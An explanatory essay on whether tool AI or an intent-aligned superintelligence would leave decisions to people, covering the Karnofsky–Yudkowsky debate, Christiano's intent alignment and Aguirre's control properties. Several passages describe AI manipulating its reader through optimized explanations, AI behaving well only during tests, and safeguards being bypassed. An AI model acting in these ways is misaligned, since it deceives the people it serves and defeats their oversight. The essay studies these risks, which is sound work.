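# Tool AI and Intent-Aligned Superintelligence: Which Would Leave Decisions to People?

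## What do "tool AI" and "intent-aligned superintelligence" mean?

Tool AI produces information, options or bounded services for people, who decide what to do with them. An intent-aligned superintelligence is far more capable than any person, tries to do what its operators want, and chooses and carries out the actions itself. Both ideas grew out of a debate about how to build very powerful AI without a catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a research charity that hoped to give a superhuman machine safe goals before anyone switched it on. Paul Christiano, a researcher who once ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, defined intent alignment in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018).

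Most of that debate concerned safety, but it also raised the question of who would make the decisions if the machines worked exactly as intended. A tool seems to leave decisions with people by design, while a faithful superintelligence could give people what they ask for but leave them less and less to decide for themselves. How far this contrast holds depends on the meaning of words that writers use loosely, such as "tool" and "control".

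Superintelligence, or ASI, means an AI system much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, a system more capable than large organizations of humans. The stricter definition matters for proposals that a person should check such a system's work, because one expert can sometimes check another, but nobody checks the work of a whole ministry alone. The operator is the person or group whose wishes the system should follow, such as a single user, a company or a government.

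### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings, pick another route or ignore the screen. A self-driving car does much the same calculation but then drives the route itself.

Karnofsky described the difference with two short programs. Both start by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given an existing set of data D. The tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions also score well, while the agent executes A. The same intelligence can therefore be used in either. Watson, the IBM system that played *Jeopardy!*, ran as an agent when it spoke its answers, but Karnofsky pointed out that it could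 instead display its top candidate answers with their scores. He thought that changing the last step in this way would make powerful AI much safer.

An agent, or autonomous AI, is AI that selects actions toward a goal and carries them out without approval at each step. Autonomy comes in degrees. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) borrows a scale from control systems engineering. At the lowest level, a machine achieves objectives that people set; at the next, it adapts to changes in its surroundings; and at the top, it develops its own objectives. The paper calls a machine "fully autonomous" only if it is at the top level and lacks responsible human oversight. A self-driving car is at the middle level, since the passenger names the destination. An intent-aligned superintelligence need not be at a higher level than the car, because its goal comes from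 its operator, but it can still make all the choices about how to achieve that goal. Few passengers care about those choices on a trip to the airport, but if the instruction is to reform a country's health service, the choices include most of what voters argue about.

Designers can also mix the two forms. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an agent's actions before they happen, which makes the agent close to a tool. A looser arrangement lets the agent act first but allows a person to override it.

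### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted superintelligent systems by what they do. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue a standing aim, possibly a very long-range one. Katja Grace observed in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), her notes for an online reading group on the book, that even an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign.

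One member of the group classed pocket calculators and search engines as oracles, industrial robots as genies, and trading systems and self-driving cars as sovereigns. The car is debatable, because one that drives to the airport, then stops and waits for another address, behaves like a genie. Bostrom thought there was only a fine line between genies and sovereigns. A genie told to keep a city's traffic moving, for example, would never reach the point where it stops and waits. He also held that each type could more or less emulate the others. An oracle can supply the blueprint for a machine that acts, and a genie or sovereign could have a preview function that describes what it will do before it does it. On this view, the types differ in how people try to control them but could ultimately achieve almost the same things.

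Bostrom's fourth type, the tool, fits his scheme badly. His table of types, which a reader quotes in Grace's next set of notes, *Superintelligence 16* (2014), defines a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour". That definition depends on how the system works inside, whereas an oracle is defined by its output. An oracle might therefore be a tool, or it might be a goal-driven agent whose only permitted action is to answer. Karnofsky cared a great deal about this difference. The oracles he had read about were either hostile minds locked in a box or minds carefully built to want to answer helpfully. He called it a category error to describe his tool as wanting anything. Genewein and colleagues are less sure that restricting a system to answering questions makes much difference. They write that a question-answering system that deals with a lasting world is an agent whose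 actions consist of text.

The word "tool" thus implies both that a system doesn't act on its own and that it doesn't seek goals. LessWrong's *Tool AI*, a wiki entry on the forum where much of this debate took place, combines the two when it contrasts a tool with an agent that has "its own action and goal-seeking behavior". But a system can act on its own without seeking a goal. Grace drew two separate axes, one for how far a machine acts on a set of preferences and one for oversight, meaning how much ongoing say people have in what it does. She imagined an AI that runs by itself, reading scientific papers all day and writing accurate, engaging science books, without steering toward any particular outcome.

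Oversight is the more useful of her axes for the question of who decides. A system counts as a tool if people decide what to do with its output, whether or not something like a goal drives it internally. Some defenders of tool AI used the word this way from early on. One of them, writing under *Superintelligence 16*, described tool AI as simply a way of using an oracle to augment the intelligence of its human operators. The drawback of this definition is that it includes oracles with aims of their own, which could shape their answers to steer people's decisions toward those aims. Its advantage is that it doesn't assume a superhuman system without goals is possible, which is itself a hard question.

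"AI is a tool" can be a description or a demand, and the two are easy to confuse. The historian Yuval Harari said on American television that AI is an agent and not just a tool. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, replied that he was wrong about current systems, because agents act with forethought and intention and reflect on themselves, and machines cannot do this. Even if she is right, a trading program still buys and sells without anyone's approval, so her description doesn't settle who decides. Other writers use the word to demand an outcome they don't treat as guaranteed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for a rule that AI systems "must remain under direct human control" as tools and never become independent actors. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter from an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, says that "we must ensure that AI remains a human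 tool". Karnofsky relied on the description when he argued that tools should be the default picture of advanced AI because practically all software to date can run as one. That was a reasonable inference about what programmers could build, but a weaker one about what they would choose to build.

### Trying to do what someone wants

Christiano calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He later called this intent alignment, to distinguish it from broader uses of "alignment." He compares such an AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer wants. The assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or know about a side effect without realizing that the employer would hate it. An aligned AI might even try to build another aligned AI and produce an unaligned one. Such mistakes don't make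 an AI less aligned, because the term refers to its motives, not its knowledge or skill.

Christiano meant the definition *de dicto* (roughly "as described"), not *de re* ("as regards the thing itself"). Suppose an AI goes to the shop to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. On the *de re* reading, the AI is not trying to do what the operator wants, because it is trying to buy apples and the operator does not want apples. On the *de dicto* reading, the AI is aligned, because it is trying to do "what the operator wants", whatever that turns out to be, and has made a mistake about what that is. Christiano granted that the *de re* reading is defensible, but he chose the narrower one because the broader reading includes many extra problems that he thought less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

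The shopper also has to judge when to ask. An aligned AI, he wrote, should decide whether to ask about apples or oranges using its best guesses about how important the choice is to the operator, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be. It may get this wrong as well. Under intent alignment, then, the AI decides whether to consult the operator, based on its estimate of whether the question is worth asking. An AI that knew the household's tastes perfectly would never need to ask, and it would still be as aligned as a system can be.

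Christiano called his own definition extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. A system isn't necessarily trying to achieve what its training rewarded, just as humans aren't trying to achieve reproductive success, even though evolution selected them for it. Christiano found "what H wants" even more problematic, and considered clarifying it part of the alignment problem. People want incompatible things, and want different things after an hour's thought.

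Value alignment is more ambitious than intent alignment because the AI pursues what is good for people by their real values, whatever they instruct. If a dictator sincerely wants a massacre, an intent-aligned system tries to carry it out, while a value-aligned system refuses. A reader of *Superintelligence 15* used this case to argue against the apparently safe types of AI. If a tyrant controlled an oracle or a genie, he argued, the rest of us would have reason to want a machine with enough autonomy to refuse a genocidal command. But when a machine overrules a person's bad decision, it also takes that decision away from them.

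Whether an AI is aligned is a separate question from whether it produces a good outcome. The aligned shopper comes home with the wrong fruit, while a machine with entirely different purposes might happen to bring oranges without being aligned. Even an operator who gets exactly what he wanted does not always end up better off.

### Alignment and autonomy as separate questions

Whether a system is aligned and whether it acts by itself are independent questions, at least in logic. A route planner only suggests a route, while a self-driving car acts by itself, and either can be aligned or misaligned.

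| | Tool: the driver chooses the route and drives | Agent: the car chooses the route and drives |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the driver or passenger | A route planner ranks roads by travel time, as the driver asked, and displays them. | A self-driving car takes its passenger where she wants to go, by the kind of road she likes. |
| Not aligned with the driver or passenger | A route planner favours roads past shops that pay for the traffic, and labels the result "fastest". | A self-driving car makes long detours to run up the fare. |

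"Aligned" is a slightly awkward word for the left-hand column, since a tool of Karnofsky's sort does not try to do anything. The equivalent for a tool is that it selects its output for what the user asked for. Alignment is always with somebody, and the crooked route planner fails its user in this sense, although it may serve the company that owns it very well. The fault need not be deliberate. A contributor to *Superintelligence 16* imagined a map service that optimizes itself on feedback from millions of drivers, including where they stop along the way, and so picks up "solutions" that nobody intended.

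The driver with the crooked planner still decides for herself, but she makes a poorer choice than she realizes. The passenger in the faithful car gets just what she wants but chooses only the destination. Better alignment would help the driver, but it wouldn't give the passenger more to decide. *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this concern to an extreme. It claims that creating superintelligent agents, even aligned ones, would probably amount to a kind of existential catastrophe, because a good future has to enhance the autonomy of individuals and groups. The post is more a quick declaration of values than a worked-out argument. Still, anyone who rejects it has to explain why autonomy matters less than the post claims, and promising better alignment doesn't do that.

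*Separating the "control problem" from the "alignment problem"*, a forum post, distinguishes alignment from control, which is whether people can monitor, limit and switch off the system. In one of its examples, Superman helps humanity and encourages it to implant a kryptonite kill switch in him. In another version, he helps just as hard but refuses to be accountable to anyone. He is aligned in both versions, and in the first he is also what researchers call corrigible, meaning he is disposed to let people correct, redirect or shut him down, and to help them do so. Corrigibility doesn't stop him from being an agent, because he still chooses for himself which falling aeroplane to catch.

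In practice the questions are less independent than they look in the table. Grace noted that the more a person directs a machine, the less it has to direct itself, and better alignment should make oversight less necessary. People watch a self-driving car closely while they distrust it, for example. If alignment research succeeds, it will likely move systems from the left-hand column to the right.

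### What counts as a person's decision

A person makes a decision when she sees the real options, understands what is at stake, could choose otherwise, and has her choice take effect. Each condition can fail while the others hold. Someone given a doctored menu can choose freely, but she does not see the real options. Someone who signs a contract in a language she cannot read may know that she could refuse without understanding what is at stake.

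To be able to choose otherwise, people need the time, knowledge and skills to override a machine's recommendation or action, according to the University of York's guidance on human control of AI. The last condition, that people's choices have an effect, fails in a scenario Christiano described in an interview with Filan (2021) on the podcast *AXRP*. A man who is very rich on paper gives instructions to his subordinates, but somehow nothing ever happens, and he cannot find out what is going on or whom to hold responsible. Christiano meant this as a likely course of events if alignment fails.

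The test does not require people to decide well or without help. For example, a patient who relies on her doctor's knowledge can still decide. The conditions can also be met to different degrees, so a decision can be more or less fully a person's own.

A related idea, meaningful human control, arose in the debate over autonomous weapons and spread from there to other machines. It means that people understand what a system does and can change or stop it, rather than just formally signing off on it. Liu and Xu (2025) describe it as a combination of understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility, and say explicitly that it is more than a right to operate the machine. *Meaningful human control* (2021) lists several properties as necessary, without claiming that they are sufficient. Among them are that people and AI have compatible pictures of the situation, that the people have both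 the ability and the authority to control the system, and that its actions link back to humans who know they are morally responsible. Such accounts mainly add responsibility to the test for a decision, since a person can make a fully informed choice and leave no trace by which anyone could hold her to it.

The version that bears most directly on superintelligence is Aguirre's. He runs the argument of *Control Inversion* (2025) on a distinction between control and alignment, which he thinks people often conflate, and he requires five properties for meaningful human control:

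- comprehensibility, so that people can understand the system;
- goal modification, so that they can change what it pursues;
- behavioural boundaries, so that they can rule some conduct out;
- decision override, so that they can reverse a particular choice;
- emergency shutdown, so that they can stop it altogether.

The list partly overlaps with the test for a decision. Decision override corresponds to being able to choose otherwise, and goal modification bears on whether a choice takes effect. Comprehensibility helps people understand their options and the stakes, though a mechanic may fully understand how a self-driving ambulance works without knowing which hospital is best for the patient. Boundaries are decisions that people make in advance about whole classes of conduct. Shutdown protects against disaster but gives people little other control, just as a passenger who can reach a train's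 emergency brake does not choose where the train goes.

A person can also have all five of Aguirre's properties and still not be the one who decides. A driver might understand her route planner and be able to change its settings or turn it off, yet never see the best route because the map leaves out a bridge that opened last week. Aguirre's properties describe her control over the machine, but deciding depends on how well she understands the choice itself. For an autonomous superintelligence, the five properties are close to a minimum, since without them people could not take back any decision the system had made. Most of them are easy to build into a tool, where the harder question is how well the person understands her options.

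*Superintelligence Strategy* borrows from medicine when it proposes that AI systems, like professional advisers, obtain informed consent for important decisions. Suppose a man has a slow-growing prostate cancer. He can have surgery, have radiotherapy, or leave the tumour alone for now and have regular tests. Treatment may cause incontinence or loss of sexual function, while waiting risks letting the cancer spread. An AI system with access to his scans and the medical literature could estimate the odds far better than his doctors, but it couldn't tell from the odds how much a year of life is worth to him compared with continence or sexual function.

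In one version, the system lays out all three options with his own chances under each. He asks questions for an afternoon, then picks the tests because he dreads incontinence more than waiting, and the hospital books them. He has made the decision, though the system did nearly all of the thinking and he contributed a preference that only he could supply.

In another version, he tells the system to manage the cancer as it judges best, keep him continent if it can, and spare him the details. Eight months later it switches him to radiotherapy. This is delegating, because he decided whom to trust and on what terms but did not decide to have radiotherapy. He keeps control of the arrangement as long as he understands what he has handed over and can take it back. An intent-aligned superintelligence is a delegate of this kind, with far wider responsibilities. In the interview with Filan, Christiano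 doubted that a society could easily take such work back from its machines. It might have no comparably efficient alternative, and machines working against it might be able to stop it from trying.

In another version, the system recommends surgery, the hospital reserves the operating theatre, and the patient gets a form with the alternatives in small print and has ten minutes to sign it. There is a human in the loop, since no surgeon will operate without the patient's signature. But he is rubber-stamping, because he doesn't really know his other options and refusing would put him at the back of the queue. The system is as much a tool here as in the first version, because it gave advice and a person acted on it.

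The case is harder when the man has the full list and a free afternoon to read it, but signs at once because the system has been right every time before. He may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. He may also be sensible, if the system really is that good. He could refuse, so the test does not clearly fail. But if he would have signed whatever was on the page, the hospital can't learn his view of surgery from his signature. Signing this way is closer to delegating the decision, except that he set no terms and the system had no information about how he feels about incontinence.

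## How would a tool AI leave decisions with people?

Karnofsky proposed tool AI in May 2012 as the alternative to a plan by the Singularity Institute, a charity that hoped to develop a "Friendly" AI, meaning one with safe goals. He put the probability of catastrophe above 90% if someone switched on such a machine, even if the charity had a formal argument that its design was Friendly and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument.

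Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. His best illustration was a comparison with cryptography, which he took from Wei Dai, a contributor to LessWrong. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers sometimes prove that a scheme is secure and then learn that it isn't, because the proof contained a mistake or its definition of "secure" left something out. Karnofsky added that the programmers might write down their values correctly and discover that the values themselves lead to catastrophe, or the machine's model of the world might contain an error that shows up only after the machine has changed much of the world. His underlying intuition was that complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way. Most engineers can do without a perfect theory because they can run something, see what breaks and fix it, but the institute would have only one attempt, with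 everything at stake.

A tool lets people read what a machine would do in pursuit of some goal and, if they find it appalling, change the goal before anything has happened. Karnofsky hoped that researchers would test any goal this way before giving it to an agent. In his argument, the human decision was thus mainly a safety device. He wanted someone to read the plan because it might be wrong, rather than because people ought to run their own affairs, and his reason weakens as the plans get better.

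### The program, line by line

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had already argued over the idea by email. Jaan Tallinn was a programmer who supported the institute, and Karnofsky wrote out for him what he called the "Google Maps AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Without the programming syntax, it runs like this:

```
goal = work out what the user wants
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
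    score = goal(outcome)
    if this is the best score so far, remember the action
report(best action)
```

The opening line turns a request into a scoring rule. Karnofsky assumed only that the program would be as good as a person at understanding what a speaker wants. The loop then goes through the possible actions one at a time. The list of actions and the data are fixed, so the program doesn't search for more of either. For each action, `predict` estimates what would happen if somebody took it. Karnofsky imagined that researchers would discover how people turn data into predictions and run the same method on much better hardware. The scoring rule scores the predicted outcome, and the program stores the action if its score is the highest so far. In symbols, the loop finds the action *a* that maximizes *u*(*f*(*a*, *D*)), where *D* is the data, *f* predicts an outcome and *u* scores it.

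The last line breaks the winning action into parts and shows what to expect at different times and under different assumptions. The user can then add a constraint or change the goal and rerun the program. If a programmer replaces `report` with `execute`, the same code becomes an agent.

Karnofsky accepted that the tool version would sometimes misunderstand a request and put the wrong option on top, but he saw no reason for it to deceive anyone. The program looks for the highest-scoring action on its list, and its own report isn't on that list. It doesn't compare ways of wording the report by what the user will do after reading them, so misleading the user wouldn't raise any number it calculates.

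Karnofsky thought that only the `predict` function had to do something that existing people and computers couldn't, and he asked Tallinn which function worried him. Tallinn also chose `predict`. He called it a rug with all the potential problems underneath, and wondered what would stop a very capable predictor from causing damage while it worked on a really hard question. Karnofsky replied that whenever people compare courses of action, they have to estimate the consequences of each without carrying it out, and he didn't see how a formula running on stored data could interfere with the world.

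Tallinn also worried that a tool might become an agent. Someone could write a trivial "master" program that keeps asking the tool for the best data packets to send over the internet in pursuit of some goal, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, and then sends them. Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would probably turn the tool into an agent. He was more afraid of a human user who asked the tool how to take over the world, and he expected that the first reckless owner of such a machine would probably succeed. He thought the tool would be safe if its user meant well and let other people keep checks on him. By his account, a tool AI leaves decisions with its user, and everyone else depends on that user's restraint.

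In the 2012 essay, Karnofsky also answered the objection that a machine must act to gather information. His tool would work with the data it had and explain what further data would help, and people would decide whether to collect it. Once they had seen that certain steps worked reliably, they could let the machine skip human review of those steps, one area at a time. This is sensible engineering, but it could also gradually turn a tool into an agent, with everyone's agreement at each stage.

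### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading researcher at the institute, replied on its behalf in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He thought the program looked simple because its difficult parts had short English names. He called four of them "magical", meaning only that nobody had said how they would work. These were understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, searching for a plan, and explaining the plan to the user.

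Searching is hard because no program can check every possible action. Even a route planner doesn't try every route. Its designers would probably start with A*, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to explore promising roads first. If that was too slow, they could use a faster variant that finds a route within a known factor of the best one. The details of the algorithm then determine which of the nearly-best routes it finds. For harder problems, Yudkowsky argued, the answer depends partly on the user's goal and partly on which solutions are easy for the program to generate. Someone choosing from the program's suggestions will therefore miss some options for reasons unrelated to her wishes.

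Running human prediction on faster hardware would not be enough either. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. It took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. No human brain could find such solutions by planning in its ordinary way, however fast it ran. People found them by doing research and writing new software, so a planner that outdoes humanity would also have to do original research. Such a planner would be much less like a map than Karnofsky's name for it suggests.

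The explanation matters most for who decides, because a user of Karnofsky's program learns her options and the stakes only from `report`. Yudkowsky pointed out that the true explanation for a pawn move that the chess computer Deep Blue recommends is a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. A tool might also recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm by reasoning alone that the protein would fold as promised. Biologists could still make the protein and test it, so people need not take an unexplained answer on faith. But the test would do little to help anyone compare the protein with options that the tool never mentioned.

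Yudkowsky thought that the obvious remedy, requiring explanations that people can understand, could bring the danger back. To meet that requirement, the program might model the user, predict what he would believe after each possible explanation, and choose the explanation that scores best. Yudkowsky adapted an example from a reader, Viliam_Bur, to show how this could be dangerous.

A man asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program predicts what he would do after reading each of several possible reports. One describes a treatment that usually works but is expensive. Another contains a forecast, described as 99.999% reliable, that he will die soon whatever he does. The program predicts that he will believe the second report and kill himself. This report is the best one available by the standards the programmers wrote down, because the disease will be gone at no cost and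 the forecast will have come true as a result of his reading it.

Other scoring rules fail in other ways. If the program scores reports by how good the final outcome is, it may tell the man something false that leads him to do the right thing. If it scores them by how happy he is, it may persuade him to take drugs. Yudkowsky argued that a program which optimizes its explanations also optimizes the person who reads them, though he didn't claim that any one of these failures was certain.

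Karnofsky's original program instead scores what the man could do. Suicide might well rank first here also, since it removes the disease and costs nothing. But then `report` would display suicide as the recommended action. The man would see at once that the program hadn't accounted for his wish to survive, and would add it as a condition. This is the kind of feedback Karnofsky wanted. In Yudkowsky's version, the man never learns that the program has selected his death, so he can't reject that choice.

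The disagreement is therefore about whether a program can produce an intelligible report without choosing it for its effect on the reader. Karnofsky thought it could, and he tried to explain how in the comments under the reply. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal reward-seeking agent. A program would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it in readable form by a fixed procedure, and answer questions about the policy's effects by another fixed procedure. It would contain no code for carrying the policy out. People would study the output, adjust the goal until the policy looked safe, and then carry it out by other means. They would automate more of the process only after many good results.

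Yudkowsky answered that AIXI had nothing readable to print. It predicts its sensory inputs by combining an enormous number of programs, which might represent the world in terms no human would recognize. He also doubted that a fixed procedure could describe a plan's effects, because people who ask about effects mean the effects they care about. Suppose two plans would get his grandmother out of a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. A program that doesn't assign value to music won't report the difference. It might also propose freeing up a lot of computer storage without reporting that this would overwrite everyone's music. A list of every consequence would be too long for anyone to finish reading.

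Karnofsky replied that he had chosen AIXI for its precision, and that ordinary programmers solve such problems all the time. Google Maps shows drivers what they need to know, even though it doesn't think like a driver. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be hard to tell from them why it recommended a film. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good ways of finding out, though neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

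Maps are a favourable example for Karnofsky's argument, because nearly all drivers care about the same few things and the designers know what those are. When the tool produces a plan for reforming a health service, somebody has to judge which consequences are worth mentioning, and that judgement shapes the decision before any minister sees the plan. Letting the minister ask questions helps only if she thinks of the right ones.

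### Which of Karnofsky's claims survive

The claim that a programmer can withhold the last step has held up fairly well. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, describes the general AI of the preceding few years as mostly a loyal assistant that seldom acted on its own. People built broadly capable systems that answered questions before they built ones they trusted to act. But Aguirre thinks this was mainly because the systems weren't yet competent enough for complex actions, and he notes that companies were already turning to autonomous agents. Tallinn's master program shows that restoring the step is as easy as omitting it.

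Karnofsky's argument about deception holds for the program he wrote down, but not for language models, whose answers don't come from a fixed `report` function. As Aguirre explains, developers train these models on a reward signal that stands in for thousands of people judging whether the model has done a good job. Training therefore favours explanations partly for their effect on readers. This is milder than the case of the sick man, since the model need not predict what a particular reader will do next. Still, nobody can rule out that some part of its training rewarded misleading answers. Whether training also gives the model goals of its own is a separate question.

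Karnofsky's claim that practically all software already runs as a tool was weak even in 2012. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without anyone's permission. Factory robots also move without approval, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice the software that prompts them for a decision and overlook the rest. Most programs act without human input because getting it would take too much time or effort, or add too little.

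Karnofsky had little support for the 90% figure, as he partly admitted. Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that a hundred careful experts would fail. He argued that human wishes are complicated but not infinitely so, and that the experts would put most of their effort into choosing the right thing to prove. The essay's strongest argument, the one about feedback, doesn't depend on the figure, but it applies to tools as well. Doctors can try a recommended drug on a few patients first, but a government can't test a new constitution that way. If it adopts one on a tool's advice, it is relying on an untested prediction, much as the Singularity Institute would have been.

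Neither side had explained exactly what people gain when a human approves a machine's suggestion. Yudkowsky said that a sound choice between tools and agents would require knowing this. He wrote that he had thought about it a good deal but hadn't got far in stating it precisely.

### Aguirre's tools

Aguirre reads the letters of AGI as autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at them). Humans combine all three to a high degree. Aguirre considers that combination dangerous in a machine and wants nobody to build one that has it. He counts AI without the full combination as tool AI. His examples, in the chapter on the Keep the Future Human site, include a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous, but neither general nor very capable), a small language model (general, but neither autonomous nor very capable) and the Go program AlphaGo (highly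 capable, but narrow). Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and would need much more careful management. He compares tool AI to a chainsaw, which can hurt people, and AI with all three properties to a pet tiger.

The auction bot would fail Karnofsky's test because it places bids without showing them to anyone. Aguirre accepts the bot because its owner has handed over one small, well-defined job. A superhuman general planner that only reports its plans would pass Karnofsky's test, but Aguirre is uneasy about it. He concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people couldn't easily make autonomous. Tallinn had the same worry fourteen years earlier. One remedy Aguirre mentions is an oracle that avoids questions about what to do. This would rule out Karnofsky's tool, which only answers questions about which action would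 be best.

Aguirre would rather get high capability by combining several AI models and some ordinary software in ways that people can follow. Some of the parts might be black boxes, but none would come close to AGI, and only the whole would be both general and highly capable. His essay also proposes laws and limits on computing power to keep developers from going further.

He sets two conditions for keeping such systems under human control. People must be centrally involved in what the system does and must not delegate key decisions to it. To the extent that the system acts by itself, guarantees must limit what it can do. The first condition depends heavily on which decisions count as key, and choosing them is itself a key decision. A cancer patient may care most about staying continent, while the hospital that configures the system treats incontinence as a side effect.

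The second condition, a guarantee, is more exact. Aguirre defines it as a stated probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other dangerous fields already publish figures such as the mean time between failures. For AI, he hopes for mathematical proofs, such as a proof that a person can always shut a system down. When he wrote, people could prove simple properties of quite short programs, and he expected AI to make such proofs possible for much longer ones.

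### Guarantees for systems that nobody wrote by hand

Such numbers are hard to get for modern AI. A chess program may play a move that nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess. Aguirre stresses that a general-purpose model is different. Its developers adjust billions of numerical weights until it performs well, and they can't reliably predict which tasks it will be able to do or how it will do them. No line of code contains the rule that it must leave key decisions to people, so they can't check for that rule by reading the code.

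Testing is the simplest way to estimate how often a system fails. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) say that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably fails less than once per million miles. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of covering that distance without failing. Testers would need about three million such miles to be 95% confident that the rate is below one failure per million miles. The estimate also holds only for conditions like those of the test, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to cautious robot cars.

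Conversation is less predictable than traffic. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of detailed evaluation. A system that can recognize a test could also behave well only during tests. Adding a second safeguard helps if the two fail independently. Two detectors that each miss one attack in a thousand would then together miss one in a million. But two language models trained on much the same text probably miss many of the same attacks, in which case they would together miss more than one in a million.

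Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose using three components instead of relying on testing alone. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check its output instead of its workings.

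The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. If a proof covers *n* steps and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the system will meet its specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When the model is wrong at one step in a thousand, a flawless proof covering a thousand steps guarantees only a 37% chance of success. Raising that to 99% requires a model that is wrong at no more than about one step in a hundred thousand. Robot engineers may reach such accuracy for a machine in a known space, but nobody has a model of a national economy that is nearly that accurate.

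People are especially hard to model, since an accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to an AGI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could instead list everything a person might do, without predicting which they will choose. The verifier must then show that the specification holds in every case. This is attractive for leaving decisions with people, because the guarantee doesn't depend on them making particular choices.

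The specification is harder. It is fairly easy to write a rule against collisions, but hard to write one that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world and the person who takes it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Programmers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues see similar trouble in a rule that a system must always follow human instructions. A rule that it must leave people with a real choice would surely be no easier to write, because it would have to define what it means for a patient to understand his options.

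*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that existing methods can't provide strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave. It describes proofs about the things around a model as more promising, such as the code it writes, the software that connects it to other programs and the barriers that contain it. A hospital could let a learned system propose drug doses and use a small verified program to block any dose above a limit before it reaches the pump. The limit would hold however the model reasoned, but the verification wouldn't show that doses below it were wise, or that the nurse knew why the system had proposed them.

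Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to extend the range of such proofs. Its £59m programme, *Safeguarded AI*, was originally meant to show that powerful AI could run power grids and supply chains behind a verified gatekeeper. In 2026 the programme shifted towards better proof software and cybersecurity, with £22m for eight projects, some of them on containing AI agents. Its director, Ammann, explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the focus changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and an international agreement to require gatekeepers had become less likely.

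One of the programme's methods applies directly to learned systems. An AI searches for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that can exist only if a neural network has the desired property, instead of proving things about the network from scratch. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns an energy-like quantity to each state of a machine. If the quantity always falls until the machine reaches its resting state, the machine must settle down. Such a function may be very hard to find, but it is much easier to check, so people need to trust only the small program that checks it.

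Ammann writes that as machines do more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions behind them, so people will have to examine those carefully. She wants AI to operate in areas that now require a human in the loop at every step. Aguirre presented guarantees as a limit on what machines may do without people, but in Ammann's proposal they are also a reason to let people stop approving each action. For example, the managers of a power grid would decide once, in the specification, which risks are acceptable, instead of approving each change to the supply. If they forgot to specify that hospitals must get power before shopping centres, the proof would still show that the system meets the specification.

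## Can a system be superhuman without pursuing goals of its own?

Karnofsky's tool depended on a planner that calculates without pursuing goals of its own, and Yudkowsky doubted that such a simple program could produce superhuman plans. Two later proposals try to keep the planning ability without giving the system such goals. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, would divide the work among many AI services with limited jobs. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, would build a system that only explains and predicts.

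### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019) complained in *Reframing Superintelligence* that studies of superintelligence had modeled it on an idealized human decision-maker. He started instead from how people produce AI, using research and development to build systems that perform tasks for them. Companies could automate one task after another, including those in AI research, until AI services did nearly everything people do, and did it better. One of those services would be developing new services. Agents would be one class of product among others, and the services together would amount to a general superintelligence even though nobody had built a single agent with general aims.

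Drexler gives translation as an example of a safe service. To translate a peace treaty well, a system might need to know more law and history than any diplomat, but he argues that broad knowledge doesn't make the task broader. The task ends when the translation is finished, and the translation is just as good if nobody signs the treaty. He accepts that neural networks might stay opaque, and proposes limiting the information and resources each one gets.

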